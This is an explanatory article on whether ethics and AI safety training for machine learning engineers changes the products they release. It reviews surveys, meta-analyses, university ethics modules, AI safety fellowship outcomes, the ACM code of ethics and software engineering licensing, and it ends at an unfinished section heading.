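# Does ethics and safety training change what machine learning engineers ship?

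## How training could change a release

Ethics and safety training for machine learning engineers covers the harm AI systems can do and how to prevent it. The harm might come from a hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men, or from an app that collects more personal data than its users know about. Universities teach the subject, professional bodies publish codes of conduct, and companies give their staff courses, checklists and software tools. Companies usually call the work of preventing such harm responsible AI (RAI), which covers fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability.

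Training can improve engineers' awareness, knowledge and attitudes without changing what they ship. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies of practitioners (people who build, evaluate or manage AI systems as a job). In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not regard fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. In later studies, participants could more often explain why these things mattered. Deng and colleagues call this awareness, and distinguish it from knowledge (the skills needed to deal with a problem) and attitudes (the weight people give responsible AI against speed to market or a model's accuracy). An engineer can have plenty of awareness but few of these skills, and give responsible AI little weight. The evidence also relies heavily on what practitioners say, since 106 of the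 161 studies used interviews and only two included controlled experiments.

### What engineers ship and who lets it go out

To ship a model, a feature or a dataset is to release it for use. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine learning engineers who had been responsible for models in live use for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*. They distinguish work that produces predictions once, usually in a report for a single business decision, from work that produces them continuously inside a product such as a voice assistant. An engineer can therefore ship a trained model or a product feature built around one, such as suggested replies in a customer-support chat. An engineer can also ship a dataset for colleagues to train or test their own models on, or an evaluation report for a manager on how well a model performs.

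Much of the time, a release is a small change to a system that is already running. The engineers generally preferred to add a new input variable rather than design a new model. One said that some of the models at work were six or seven years old, and another's team retrained its model every day on fresh data. A lesson about one dramatic launch decision does not fit this work well, because engineers make many small release decisions, most of them routine.

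Ten of the 18 described releasing in stages, for instance to test machines first and then to a growing share of customers. Engineers reviewed the results and approved each move to the next stage by hand, so they do have a say in what ships. But they usually judged the results by a product metric, such as click or cancellation rates, which they had agreed with product managers, analysts or customers. At one company the product team validated every model change, and a change could be fully released if it brought a statistically significant rise in subscriptions. A model could pass that test while treating one group of customers badly.

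Engineers and designers tend to think the product manager, who sets a product's priorities and prepares it for release, makes the decisions. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product roles. They conclude that product managers act as "guardrails", upholding standards that come from above. The managers themselves, however, say that higher management makes the ethical decisions. An engineer who wants to stop a release may therefore have trouble finding out who has the authority to stop it.

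### The kinds of intervention

In a course, students or employees work through readings, cases and discussion, often over several weeks. A code of ethics is a written statement of duties from a professional body or an employer. The Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computing professionals, publishes a well-known one. A certificate shows that someone has passed an exam or completed a programme. A workplace module is short training from an employer, often online and often in a new employee's first weeks. A checklist gives a team questions to answer or tasks to complete during development, such as testing a speech model on different accents. A toolkit is software that helps with such tasks. For example, a fairness toolkit measures how a model's results differ between groups of people and offers ways to reduce the differences.

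Courses, codes, certificates and modules are meant to influence engineers, who then have to remember the lesson when it applies, perhaps two years later and under a deadline. Checklists and toolkits are available during the work, but people still have to use them and act on the results.

Ethics teaching is common but far from universal. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners. Of these, 45% said ethical issues had definitely come up during their first months with their employer, and 14% said they definitely had not. In the survey by Smith and colleagues, 43% of respondents had taken training in ethical or responsible AI. Smith and colleagues count taking the training as a responsible practice, alongside bias tests and audits. This is reasonable for their purposes, but it doesn't show whether the people who took the training then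 did anything differently.

### From a lesson to a changed release

Suppose a course teaches engineers that a model can be accurate on average and still fail badly for a small group of users. For that lesson to change a release, an engineer has to notice this flaw in the model they are working on, judge that it matters enough to act on, and raise it with someone. A person with the authority to change or delay the release then has to do so.

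The engineer's part of this sequence resembles a model of moral behaviour by the psychologist James Rest. *The emerging trends of healthcare professions' ethics education in recent 10 years* describes the model as running from moral sensitivity (recognising an ethical issue) through judgement (working out what is right) and motivation (putting moral values first) to action. According to *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience*, sensitivity is a precondition for ethical reasoning but is not the same as judgement or intent. Rest's model ends with the individual's own act, but software is released by organisations, which can ship a product unchanged even when an engineer recognises a problem, judges it well and speaks up.

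Ethical decisions can be hard to notice because a default setting or a choice of test data does not look like a moral question. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), which draws on interviews with 40 developers, concludes that they have some authority to intervene but often do not realise how many ethical decisions they make. Two engineers who notice the same issue may also judge it differently. One may see collecting location data as an intrusion, and the other as ordinary product work. Engineers who do have a concern may not raise it. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) points to organisational silence, in which employees may say nothing if they believe that speaking up is ineffective or risky.

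Even an engineer who notices a problem, judges it serious and speaks up can fail to change the release. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers about ethical concerns at work and interviewed 21 of them. One interviewee had to write software that rounded down the GPS coordinates of properties when checking whether they qualified for insurance. He saw that the rounding would wrongly deny some people cover, which he thought serious, having once lost many of his own belongings in a flood. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client told him she did not care, and his manager threatened to fire him. He had better luck when he reported a fault in construction-crane safety simulations. Several crane accidents had been in the news and everybody was on edge, and a big investigation traced the fault to a data entry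 error.

Olson and colleagues put questions about these later steps to the 123 respondents who saw ethical issues in their employer's software. About 19% of those who answered said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues, and about 27% said their views rarely or never influenced the final product. These results suggest a less severe problem than the insurance case does. But the percentages are of respondents, not flaws, so someone outside the 27% may still have lost many of the arguments.

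Engineers can fix some flaws without asking permission, and in those cases training can change the product without the last two steps. For example, Shankar and colleagues interviewed an engineer who worked on a customer-support chatbot that might guess a business's opening hours. The team filtered out suggested replies that contained a time.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Take 100 releases, each with one serious flaw. Engineers notice 40 of the flaws. They raise half of those, which makes 20; this rate covers both judging that a flaw matters and speaking up about it. Managers change the release in 20% of the cases that reach them, so 4 releases go out fixed and 96 go out flawed. If *n* is the share of flaws that engineers notice, *r* the share of those that they raise, and *c* the share of those that lead to a change, then

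fixed releases = 100 × *n* × *r* × *c* = 100 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 4.

| Situation | Engineers notice | They raise, of those | Managers act on, of those | Releases fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 40% | 50% | 20% | 4 |
| Training improves noticing | 60% | 50% | 20% | 6 |
| Managers act more often | 40% | 50% | 60% | 12 |

Training that raised the share of flaws engineers notice from 40% to 60% would count as a success in most classrooms, but here it would fix only two more releases, for a total of 6. Leaving noticing at 40% and raising the last step, in which managers act on what they hear, from 20% to 60% would fix eight more. This comparison somewhat favors the last step, which rises by 40 percentage points instead of 20, but even a 20-point rise in that step would bring the total to 8. Because the rates multiply, the total grows by the same proportion as the rate that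 is raised, and the lowest rate has the most room to grow. Even perfect noticing would fix only 10 releases. In a company where managers act on 80% of what they hear and engineers notice 10% of the flaws, improving noticing could help more than improving the last step.

The example assumes that the steps are independent, so that changing one rate leaves the others the same. That is doubtful. The 20 extra flaws that engineers notice after training may be subtler, and if managers act on only a tenth of those that reach them, the total is 5 instead of 6. Managers who begin to act may also encourage engineers to speak up. If engineers then raised 70% of the flaws they notice instead of 50%, the last row of the table would give about 17. Olson and colleagues found that respondents who often gave their views to senior colleagues also tended to say that those views influenced the product (a rank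 correlation of 0.585, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This suggests that the steps are not independent, whichever way the influence runs.

The calculation also counts all flaws as equally serious and every changed release as fixed. It doesn't account for false alarms or for flaws that someone else would have caught anyway.

### Four levels of evaluation and the transfer of training

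Trainers commonly evaluate their work at four levels, which Donald Kirkpatrick of the University of Wisconsin set out in the 1950s. The definitions below follow Kirkpatrick Partners' *The New World Kirkpatrick Model* (2018), and the software examples are invented.

- Reaction: how far participants find the training favourable, engaging and relevant to their jobs. Engineers give a fairness workshop 4.5 out of 5.
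- Learning: how far they acquire the intended knowledge, skills, attitude, confidence and commitment. They pass a quiz on ways to measure bias.
- Behaviour: how far they apply the training back on the job. They test their next model separately on older and younger users.
- Results: how far the outcomes that the training was for come about. Fewer biased models go out.

In the worked example, noticing and raising belong to behaviour, and the count of fixed releases belongs to results. Evaluators find the lower levels much easier to measure. In health education, where the scheme is popular, *Applications of the Kirkpatrick Model in Post-secondary Health Sciences Education* reports that 88% of the studies it reviewed assessed reaction, mostly by asking participants, and 85% assessed learning. *Technology-enhanced training for prehospital mass-casualty incident preparedness* adds a level between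 learning and behaviour for people who perform well in a simulation, because this is more than recalling facts but less than doing the job. A realistic coding exercise in a course would belong at that level too. Ethics training is also hard to evaluate. *How Do We Know What Works?* (Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 243 studies of 380 ethics trainings because earlier pooled analyses had found a positive effect overall but large differences between programmes.

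Researchers use the term "transfer of training" for applying at work, effectively and over time, what people learned in training. In a 1988 review, Baldwin and Ford drew attention to the "transfer problem", which *Transfer of training from an internal medicine boot camp to the workplace* summarises as training having minimal impact on conduct at work. In their model, the trainee, the design of the training and the work environment all influence transfer. *Assessing the effectiveness of a sexual and reproductive health and rights training* explains that the model also divides transfer into generalisation, which means applying the lesson to one's own job, and maintenance, which means continuing to apply it. An engineer who learned to test for bias on a loan dataset generalises by testing a speech model, and maintains the habit by still doing so a year later. Even after a good course, the engineer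 may do neither if the job leaves no time for testing.

### What a study can measure

A vignette is a short written scenario that participants read before saying what they would do. For example, a vignette might describe a manager who wants to ship a face-recognition feature on Friday, though nobody has tested it on darker skin, and ask whether the participant would approve it. Vignettes are cheap to run and present every participant with the same case, but participants risk nothing by refusing a hypothetical release.

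Self-report measures rely on what people say about their own knowledge or conduct, as when an engineer ticks a box to say that she usually tests for bias. In *A New Digital Divide?*, Miklian and Hoelscher (2025) surveyed software developers in Silicon Valley about both hypothetical choices and past experience. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), 74% of the 421 respondents said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, a hypothetical choice much like a vignette. Over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Neither figure measures what the developers built.

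Observed behaviour is conduct that researchers record without asking the person. For example, they can check a project's logs to see whether the bias test ran before the release. This comes closest to what an employer wants to know, though running a test doesn't mean that anyone fixed a flaw.

Studies of training often report their findings as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). Suppose trained engineers find an average of 6 out of 10 privacy flaws planted in a piece of code, untrained engineers find 5, and the standard deviation is 2. Then *d* = (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. An effect size doesn't show what the researchers measured, so a *d* of 0.5 on a quiz is a very different result from a *d* of 0.5 on flaws in released products.

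Self-selection occurs when people choose whether to take part, and those who do differ from those who do not. Engineers who sign up for an optional fairness course may already have tested their models more carefully than their colleagues, and anyone comparing the two groups afterwards would wrongly attribute that difference to the course. Self-selection also affects who answers surveys. Widder and colleagues sought out engineers who had ethical concerns, and they warn that their results cannot show how common any concern is.

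## Courses before the job: engineering ethics, computing ethics and AI safety

Universities usually teach ethics to future engineers either in a separate course or in short modules inside technical courses. The University of Michigan long relied on a two-credit course for final-year computing students called "Professionalism". Its computing department has decided that the course is outdated and comes too late in the degree, according to *WIP: Teaching Empathy, Leadership, and Ethics in Computing* (Padiyath, 2026). The department piloted a new ethics course in 2025–26 and planned to make it compulsory from autumn 2026 for about 300 students a term.

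Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme instead adds short ethics sessions to existing computer science courses. The University of Toronto has run a similar programme since 2020, in which a computer scientist and a philosopher design and teach each module together. A typical module has two hours of class time, a video or quiz beforehand and some graded work, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*. In a machine learning course, students learn how recommender systems work at the scale of Netflix or Facebook, then discuss whether such a system should optimise for users' preferences or for something else, such as the variety of what they see. In another module, students learn how databases delete data, then consider when a company should grant a user's deletion request.

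AI safety courses are newer, and most are outside degree programmes. They cover the risks of advanced AI, including the risk that a system pursues aims its developers did not intend. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit in London, has taught thousands of people online, mainly through set readings and small discussion groups. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is an in-person course of about a month, in which participants write code to train, inspect and test models. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a full-time research fellowship. Fellows spend ten to twelve weeks on a project under an experienced researcher, who may work at a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable general-purpose models).

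Ethics teachers have many aims. Martin, Conlon and Bowe (2021), in *A Multi-level Review of Engineering Ethics Education*, sorted the goals they found in the literature into 12 categories, including recognising ethical issues, knowing professional standards and developing good character. They cite an earlier review that found no consensus on which methods serve these goals best. They report that the prevailing approach concentrates on the individual engineer facing a dilemma. Other teachers ask how the profession, employers and public policy shape what an engineer can do. This second approach is more relevant to releases, which often depend on managers as well as engineers.

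### What students report about embedded modules

*Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports surveys of Harvard students after each session of the university's pilot. More than 80% in every course agreed that the session was interesting, and in all but two courses more than 80% said they would like to learn more about ethics in later computing courses. These answers belong to the reaction level of Kirkpatrick's scheme. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports that the modules at Northeastern University improved students' attitudes and made them feel more prepared for ethical problems in their careers. However, students can feel more prepared without being better at finding a flaw.

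University of Toronto researchers have evaluated ethics modules in computing courses, including their effects on students at work. In 2022 Diane Horton and colleagues reported that two modules in an early programming course had increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in identifying and raising ethical issues. In 2023 they found that more modules were not necessarily better, and that a modest number spread over a degree might be enough to sustain those attitudes. Their 2024 study examined whether the modules had made students on work placements better at recognising ethical issues there, and whether the students thought the modules had helped them deal with those issues. In the abstracts in the university's *Publications and Presentations*, the team describes the results as suggestive and calls for further assessment. In a university article about a teaching award, Horton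 was firmer, saying the team had evidence that the modules had helped students both recognise ethical issues at work and deal with them.

Some of the placement students said they had acted differently. One had changed a product by adding accessibility features that nobody had asked for. Another, a data engineer, handled personal data more carefully after realising that an employer might have collected it unethically. But the students were describing their own conduct, and the programme selected these comments for its own website. The team also compares students who took modules with a control group who did not, which is a better test than testimonials. The comparison mainly uses a questionnaire about ethical awareness and self-efficacy (confidence in being able to do something), so even a clear difference would not show what the students built.

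### The pooled results

In *Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* (2017), a meta-analysis of ethics courses in the sciences, Watts, Medeiros and colleagues pooled 150 effect sizes from 66 studies. The average effect was *d* = 0.48, close to what is conventionally called a "medium" effect.

A percentile makes this easier to picture. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.48 puts the average person who took a course above about 68% of the people who did not. With no effect the figure would be 50%. The effect varied a good deal with the outcome, the course and the test:

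| Group of results | Effect size (*d*) | Share of untrained people whom the average trained person outscores |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.48 | 68% |
| Tests of knowledge | 0.78 | 78% |
| Tests of moral judgement | 0.25 | 60% |
| Voluntary courses | 0.52 | 70% |
| Mandatory courses | 0.26 | 60% |
| Peer-reviewed studies | 0.59 | 72% |
| Unpublished studies | 0.25 | 60% |
| Tests written in-house | 0.77 | 78% |
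| Standard tests | 0.32 | 63% |

A university or company that makes ethics training compulsory should therefore expect an effect size closer to 0.26 than to 0.48. At 0.26, the average trained person would rank at about the 60th percentile of the untrained group. Self-selection, rather than compulsion itself, could explain much of the gap between the two figures, because mandatory courses include people who would not have chosen to attend.

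The gap between peer-reviewed and unpublished studies may mean that disappointing evaluations are less likely to be published. The gap between tests may arise because teachers who write their own tests ask about what their course covered, whereas standard tests also cover material the teachers left out. Few evaluators have shown that their tests measure what they are supposed to, so neither figure is completely reliable.

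In the analysis by Watts and colleagues, courses under 8 hours had an effect of 0.61, compared with 0.39 for courses of 16 hours or more. This does not show that teachers should shorten their courses. Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2022) point out in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* that the analysis pooled outcomes that are easy to improve with ones that are hard to improve. If short courses mostly tested knowledge and long courses mostly tested judgement, short courses would look better whatever their quality. When Katsarov and colleagues analysed knowledge and judgement separately, they found no significant effect of length on either.

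Watts and colleagues also found larger effects for stand-alone courses than for ethics teaching embedded in other courses. So did Antes, Murphy and colleagues in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009), which covered 26 earlier evaluations and judged the overall effect modest. Many computing teachers believe embedding works better. *Embedded Ethics in CS* (2025), for example, cites research in favour of teaching ethical issues together with the technical content they arise from. Both may be right. A stand-alone course can spend a whole term on topics that an ethics test is likely to include, while an embedded module may get two hours. But embedding is meant to help engineers remember the ethical question when they next build a recommender system, and an end-of-term test can't measure that.

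The 2017 analysis has no outcome category for conduct observed at work. Of its 150 effect sizes, 87 are for knowledge, moral reasoning or moral judgement. A knowledge question might ask which of several activities does not count as a contribution to a research paper. The Defining Issues Test, a common measure of moral judgement, presents dilemmas and scores how far people put principles ahead of self-interest and convention when weighing reasons. An engineer could do well on both kinds of test and still approve a model without looking at its errors for older users.

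### Rehearsal, discussion and emotion

Katsarov and colleagues pooled 75 effect sizes from 30 studies of courses in the responsible conduct of research, and analysed each kind of outcome separately. The average effect was 0.69 for behaviour, 0.64 for knowledge and 0.41 for judgement. Their behaviour category included planned as well as actual behaviour, along with measures of moral courage and self-efficacy, so the 0.69 is not a measure of conduct alone. One of their examples of a behavioural measure is careless answering of a questionnaire. The behaviour average is also based on only five effect sizes, from 121 people.

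Their main finding is that practical courses had larger average effects than what they call deliberative courses. In deliberative courses, students discuss concrete ethical problems but leave out the psychological and emotional side of dealing with them. In practical courses, students imagine how they would handle the problem themselves, for instance in a role play, and deal with the feelings and pressures involved. On tests of judgement, the average effect was 0.63 for practical courses and 0.13 for deliberative ones. On tests of knowledge, it was 1.01 for practical courses and 0.48 for deliberative ones. Half of the 99 research-integrity teachers in a European survey considered the discussion of cases the best approach.

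This seems to contradict Watts and colleagues, who found smaller effects for courses that used highly emotional cases. Part of the explanation may be that the two teams measured different things. An emotional case has upsetting content, such as a patient's death, and a student who only reads about it may be moved but has nothing to decide. A student who plays a product manager with an impatient client is emotionally involved even if the case is about a minor delay. Watts and colleagues also found strong effects for courses that taught students to analyse emotions and anticipate consequences. Upsetting material could interfere with that thinking, while rehearsal gives students practice at it.

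The samples and methods also differ. Only 13 of the 66 studies in the earlier analysis met Katsarov and colleagues' criteria, mainly because many of the others covered ethics outside research. The earlier team pooled all outcomes, whereas Katsarov and colleagues separated them and adjusted for several features of a course at once. In their model for judgement, the advantage of practical over deliberative courses grows from 0.50 to 1.10 after adjustment. The adjusted estimate may be unreliable because it is double the original, the model includes only 23 effect sizes, and Katsarov and colleagues chose their final models from hundreds of candidates.

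The two analyses give teachers some reason to have students act out decisions, but little reason to look for more harrowing cases. Students could, for example, rehearse telling a manager that a model is not ready. Neither analysis shows that students who do such exercises go on to speak up at work.

### Engineering students over four years

The best-known long-term study suggests that a few hours of ethics teaching may have to compete with the rest of an engineering degree. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), the sociologist Erin Cech surveyed 326 engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Olin College and Smith College. The surveys ran from their first year until 18 months after graduation. Students rated how important three things were to a successful career: professional and ethical responsibilities,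 understanding the consequences of technology, and understanding how people use machines. They also rated how much they personally cared about improving society, helping others in need, being active in their community and promoting racial understanding, and Cech averaged these four ratings into a "social consciousness" scale.

Students' concern for public welfare fell during their degrees, and it did not recover among those who took engineering jobs. Their average score on the social consciousness scale dropped from 2.94 in the first year to 2.74 in the fourth. The reported standard errors imply a fall of about a quarter of a standard deviation. That is roughly as large as the average gain from a mandatory ethics course in Watts and colleagues' analysis, although the two figures measure different things. *Trained to Disengage?* (Cech, 2010), an earlier paper from the same project, shows a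 larger fall on one question. Among 245 students, the average rating for the importance of understanding the consequences of technology fell from 4.39 to 3.94 out of 5 by the third year.

Cech blames what she calls a culture of disengagement, in which teachers and students treat social questions as separate from "real" engineering. In IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, she said that a single ethics class, separate from the technical content, may be part of the problem. She would rather see ethics come up in courses on circuits and thermodynamics.

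Cech's best evidence is that students who thought their programme emphasised ethical and social issues later expressed more concern for public welfare. In the 2010 paper she describes this relationship as causal, which seems too strong, because students who already care about such issues may be more likely to notice when a lecturer raises them. Smith College scored highest on these measures of emphasis, yet concern fell among its students too. Cech also had no comparison group from other subjects, so the decline might be due to age rather than engineering education.

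A later study did not find the decline. Howland, Jesiek and colleagues (2024), in *Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students*, followed students at Arizona State University, Brigham Young University, the Colorado School of Mines and Purdue University from 2015 to 2019. They measured social consciousness with four questions nearly identical to Cech's. Among 278 students, the average was 2.97 in the first year and 2.95 in the fourth, a difference that chance could easily explain. More students came to disagree that an engineer's first duty is to the employer. On eight questions about professional ethics and what to do in difficult situations, the average number of correct answers rose from 5.57 to 5.91.

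The two groups of students started with almost the same level of concern, so the difference must come from something that happened later. They attended different universities and started more than a decade apart. Howland and colleagues note that the 2016 election and national arguments about race took place while their students were at university, which may have kept those students thinking about social questions. Only 226 of the 757 students who answered the first survey answered all three, although their initial scores were similar to those of the students who did not.

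Howland and colleagues conclude that ethics education is having a positive effect, but their data can't establish this because they did not compare students who had ethics teaching with students who had none. The average gain of a third of a correct answer over four years could come from general maturity, work placements or having seen the questions before. Both long-term studies describe what happens to engineering students on average, and neither isolates the effect of an ethics course.

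Howland and colleagues also summarise a study by Harding and colleagues, who surveyed 450 engineering students twice, two years apart. The students' ethical reasoning improved on the Defining Issues Test and they volunteered more, but they also became more likely to cheat, which the reasoning scores alone would not have shown. Opportunities and pressure to cheat may simply have increased as courses got harder.

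### Course-takers who report more misconduct of their own

Virginia Tech's graduate course "Engineering Ethics and the Public" spends a semester on cases in which engineers and officials harmed the public. The main ones are the lead contamination of drinking water in Washington, DC, and in Flint, Michigan, which the course's teachers helped to expose. Mazzola, Roy and Edwards surveyed Virginia Tech alumni for *Association between a graduate-level ethics course and engineering students' priorities, ethical awareness*, published in November 2026. They compared 65 people who had taken the course between 2010 and 2020 with 68 from the university's environmental and water engineering programme who had not.

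Thirty-five percent of the course-takers said they had knowingly behaved unethically at least once, versus 13% of the comparison group. Adjusted for gender, work experience, degree and year of enrolment, the gap was 23 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 9 to 39). Course-takers also thought that more of their profession was unethical (median 25% versus 15%). Both groups put ethical behaviour at or near the top of their career priorities.

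The course might have made conduct worse. Students who spend a semester studying dishonest engineers might come to see dishonesty as normal, and Mazzola and colleagues say they can't rule this out.

If the course made people better at recognising unethical conduct, that would produce the same figures. Suppose two engineers each left an awkward data point out of a report five years ago. The one who took the course now considers this unethical and reports it in the survey, while the other has forgotten it or thinks of it as tidying up. Only the first adds to the 35%, although both did the same thing. Course-takers rated the course highly for its effect on their ability to recognise ethical dilemmas, which fits this explanation, though the rating is again their own opinion. The course may also have made people more willing to admit lapses they had always recognised.

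Self-selection could explain the gap even if the course had no effect. The course was an elective, so people with strict standards, or who felt guilty about past conduct, may have been more likely to choose it, and nobody surveyed them beforehand. Of the course-takers, 32% had completed a PhD, against 10% of the comparison group, and people who spend longer in research have more chances to misbehave. The adjustment for degree accounts for some of this difference, but the samples are small. About 40% of the invited course-takers took part, compared with 21% of the others, so the two sets of respondents may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

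Better recognition seems a more likely explanation than worse conduct, because the question depends on each person's own idea of what is unethical, and the course set out to change that idea. A better survey would ask about specific acts, such as leaving out data or signing off a test that nobody ran, and when they happened, since the course could not have caused acts that came before it. A company that judged its ethics training by the number of problems its engineers report would have the same problem, because a rise might mean that the engineers had become more careless or more observant.

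When course-takers were asked to name the two most meaningful assignments, 60% chose a mock press conference that takes three to five hours in all, and the second most common choice, at 51%, was a semester-long project that takes about 40 hours. In the press conference, students play the officials responsible for Washington's water and answer questions that an angry public asked the real officials in 2004. They know only what the officials knew at the time. They can admit the danger, play it down or blame another agency. Classmates play that agency's officials, who might protect them in return for not being blamed. Afterwards the students watch recordings of the real event, and many are surprised to find that they gave much the same answers as the officials and had knowingly deceived the public.

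Katsarov and colleagues favour this kind of practical exercise. Students discover that they too may give way under pressure, which is hard to learn from a reading list. But a rating of "most meaningful" is a reaction, and a student who is shocked by a performance in class may or may not do better in front of a real client.

### AI safety courses and the people who enter the labs

Organisers of AI safety programmes measure success differently, mostly by counting how many alumni go on to work in the field. BlueDot Impact reported in 2024 that the share of people from its 2022 alignment course who worked on AI safety had risen from 5% to 37%. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) But many of these people took the course because they already wanted to change careers, and the field was growing, so some would have found such jobs without it.

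The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) drew on responses from 72 people, 46% of all alumni of the first four MATS programmes. Of these 72, 78% were working on alignment or the control of AI systems, and only one was working on AI capabilities, which means making models more powerful. In 2025 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, reported on a check of the LinkedIn profiles and personal websites of 242 of the 292 alumni who had finished the programme before that year. About 80% were working on AI safety, and about 10% on capabilities.

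The share in safety work is nearly the same in both counts, but the share in capabilities work is about seven times as high in the second. The second count includes later groups of fellows, and some people may have changed jobs between the counts. Another likely reason is that alumni in capabilities work were less inclined to answer a survey from a safety programme. Counting from public profiles doesn't depend on alumni responding, so other programmes would benefit from using the same method.

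Neither count shows what the fellows would have done without the programme. MATS asked them about this, for example whether their publications would have happened anyway. Their answers are some evidence, but people are poor judges of what they would have done otherwise, and a grateful former fellow may give the programme too much credit. MATS also selects its fellows from a large pool of applicants, many of whom have already done safety research. A programme that admits people who are likely to succeed will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more convincing. ARENA surveys its participants at the start and end of the course, which can show that they feel more skilled but not how their careers would have gone without it.

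If these programmes do put people into frontier labs who would not otherwise be there, they change who works in the labs, which is different from changing how people there work. Suppose a MATS alumna gets the one vacancy on a lab's team that tests models before release. If the runner-up would have been just as careful, the lab's releases will be no different, even though the programme can count a success. If the runner-up would have missed a dangerous behaviour that she catches, the programme has improved a release by changing who does the job. To show that training changed how she works, an evaluator would need to compare her with herself before the course, or with a similar colleague who never took it.

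Career figures can indicate something about who enters the field, but they don't measure what people do there. An alumnus at a lab may write papers on alignment and have no say over any release. The usual scoring, which counts careers in safety, treats the tenth of MATS alumni who work on capabilities as losses. That may be a mistake, because some of them may help to build the models that companies release. If the training made them more careful in that work, it could affect a product more directly than another research paper would.

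## Codes of ethics, oaths and certificates

Professional bodies use codes, oaths and certificates to hold engineers to a standard after their courses end. The consequences of falling short vary widely, and only a licence allows anyone to stop an engineer from doing the work.

| Instrument | What it asks | What can happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Professional code | Follow stated duties, such as reporting risks | The professional body can expel a member, who can go on working |
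| Oath | Make a public promise to act well | Usually nothing formal |
| Licence | Pass exams, gain experience and follow a regulator's rules | The regulator can withdraw the licence, and with it the right to do the work that requires one |
| Certificate for a person | Pass an exam and keep up to date | The issuer can withdraw the certificate, but the holder can go on working |
| Certification of an organisation | Run certain processes and let an auditor inspect them | The certifier can withdraw the certificate, but the company can go on releasing products |

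Machine learning engineers have no equivalent of the oaths taken in some other professions. Engineering has a long tradition of oaths, and many Canadian engineering graduates still accept an obligation at a ceremony and receive an iron ring to wear. Bank employees in the Netherlands have had to take an oath since 2015, and a disciplinary body can punish those who break the rules of conduct that go with it.

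### The ACM code and its enforcement

The best-known code of ethics in computing comes from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The current version (ACM, 2018) is meant for everyone who works in computing, including non-members, and several of its principles apply directly to releases. Under the code, engineers should collect only the personal information a system needs and take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce risks in machine learning systems. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently or not deploy it. They must also report signs of risk that might result in harm, and they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.

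These duties would have supported the engineer whose manager threatened to fire him over the insurance software. But ACM could not have protected his job, and it could have disciplined the manager only if the manager was a member.

Under the enforcement procedure in force in 2022, ACM could send a member a letter of admonishment, bar them from its conferences or publications, or suspend or expel them. After a full hearing, three-quarters of the ACM Council had to vote for a penalty. ACM could also decline a complaint if another organisation had a more substantial interest in it, as could be true of many disputes between engineers and employers. ACM kept proceedings as confidential as it reasonably could, so other engineers had few cases to learn from.

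In 2023 Communications of the ACM, the association's magazine, reported that ACM received only 5 to 10 complaints a year under the code, of which 2 to 5 were within its scope and had enough evidence to investigate. ACM received about 100 a year under its publication policies, which cover matters such as plagiarism. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 revision of the code, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous version, but "It didn't happen a lot." He said ACM now preferred to talk people through their decisions, and hoped the code would become part of the industry's "ethical ambience". An engineer who ships a flawed model therefore has little reason to fear ACM. If the code changes what engineers ship, it probably does so by persuading people or giving them something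 to cite in an argument.

### Why most software engineers have no licence

In the United States, each state licenses professional engineers, and its licensing board can suspend or revoke a licence. A civil engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose the right to approve another, so they have a strong reason to refuse. The client can't ask an unlicensed colleague to sign instead.

Texas became the first state to license software engineers in 1998, according to *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), an article from the National Society of Professional Engineers. A national licensing exam followed in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and NCEES, the national exam council, decided to end it after April 2019. In April 2017, the software exam had 15 first-time candidates, while chemical engineering had 317 and even naval architecture and marine engineering had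 55.

Tim Miller, the council's director of exam services, suggested two reasons for the low numbers to NSPE. Few people with software engineering degrees were taking even the introductory exam that normally comes first, and state boards were not regulating software engineering, so engineers had little reason to get a licence. Most American engineers in other fields don't have one either. States commonly exempt people who work in-house for a manufacturer or other business, and a machine learning engineer at a software company has much the same kind of job. NSPE wants to end such exemptions, which exist to varying degrees in 53 US states and territories, though it accepts that a licence doesn't guarantee safety.

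ACM, computing's own professional body, also opposed licensing. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* gives the argument in favour, that errors in safety-critical software can cause unacceptable losses. But the ACM Council thought it was wrong to assume that software engineering suited the existing licensing system. ACM withdrew from a joint committee with another professional body because the committee had become too closely associated with licensing, according to Communications of the ACM.

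A licence for machine learning engineers would do little if it only required them to pass an exam. Civil engineers get their power from laws that reserve certain decisions for licensed people. A comparable law for AI would have to specify which releases need a licensed engineer's approval, and regulators would have to agree on what that engineer should check.

### An experiment with the ACM code

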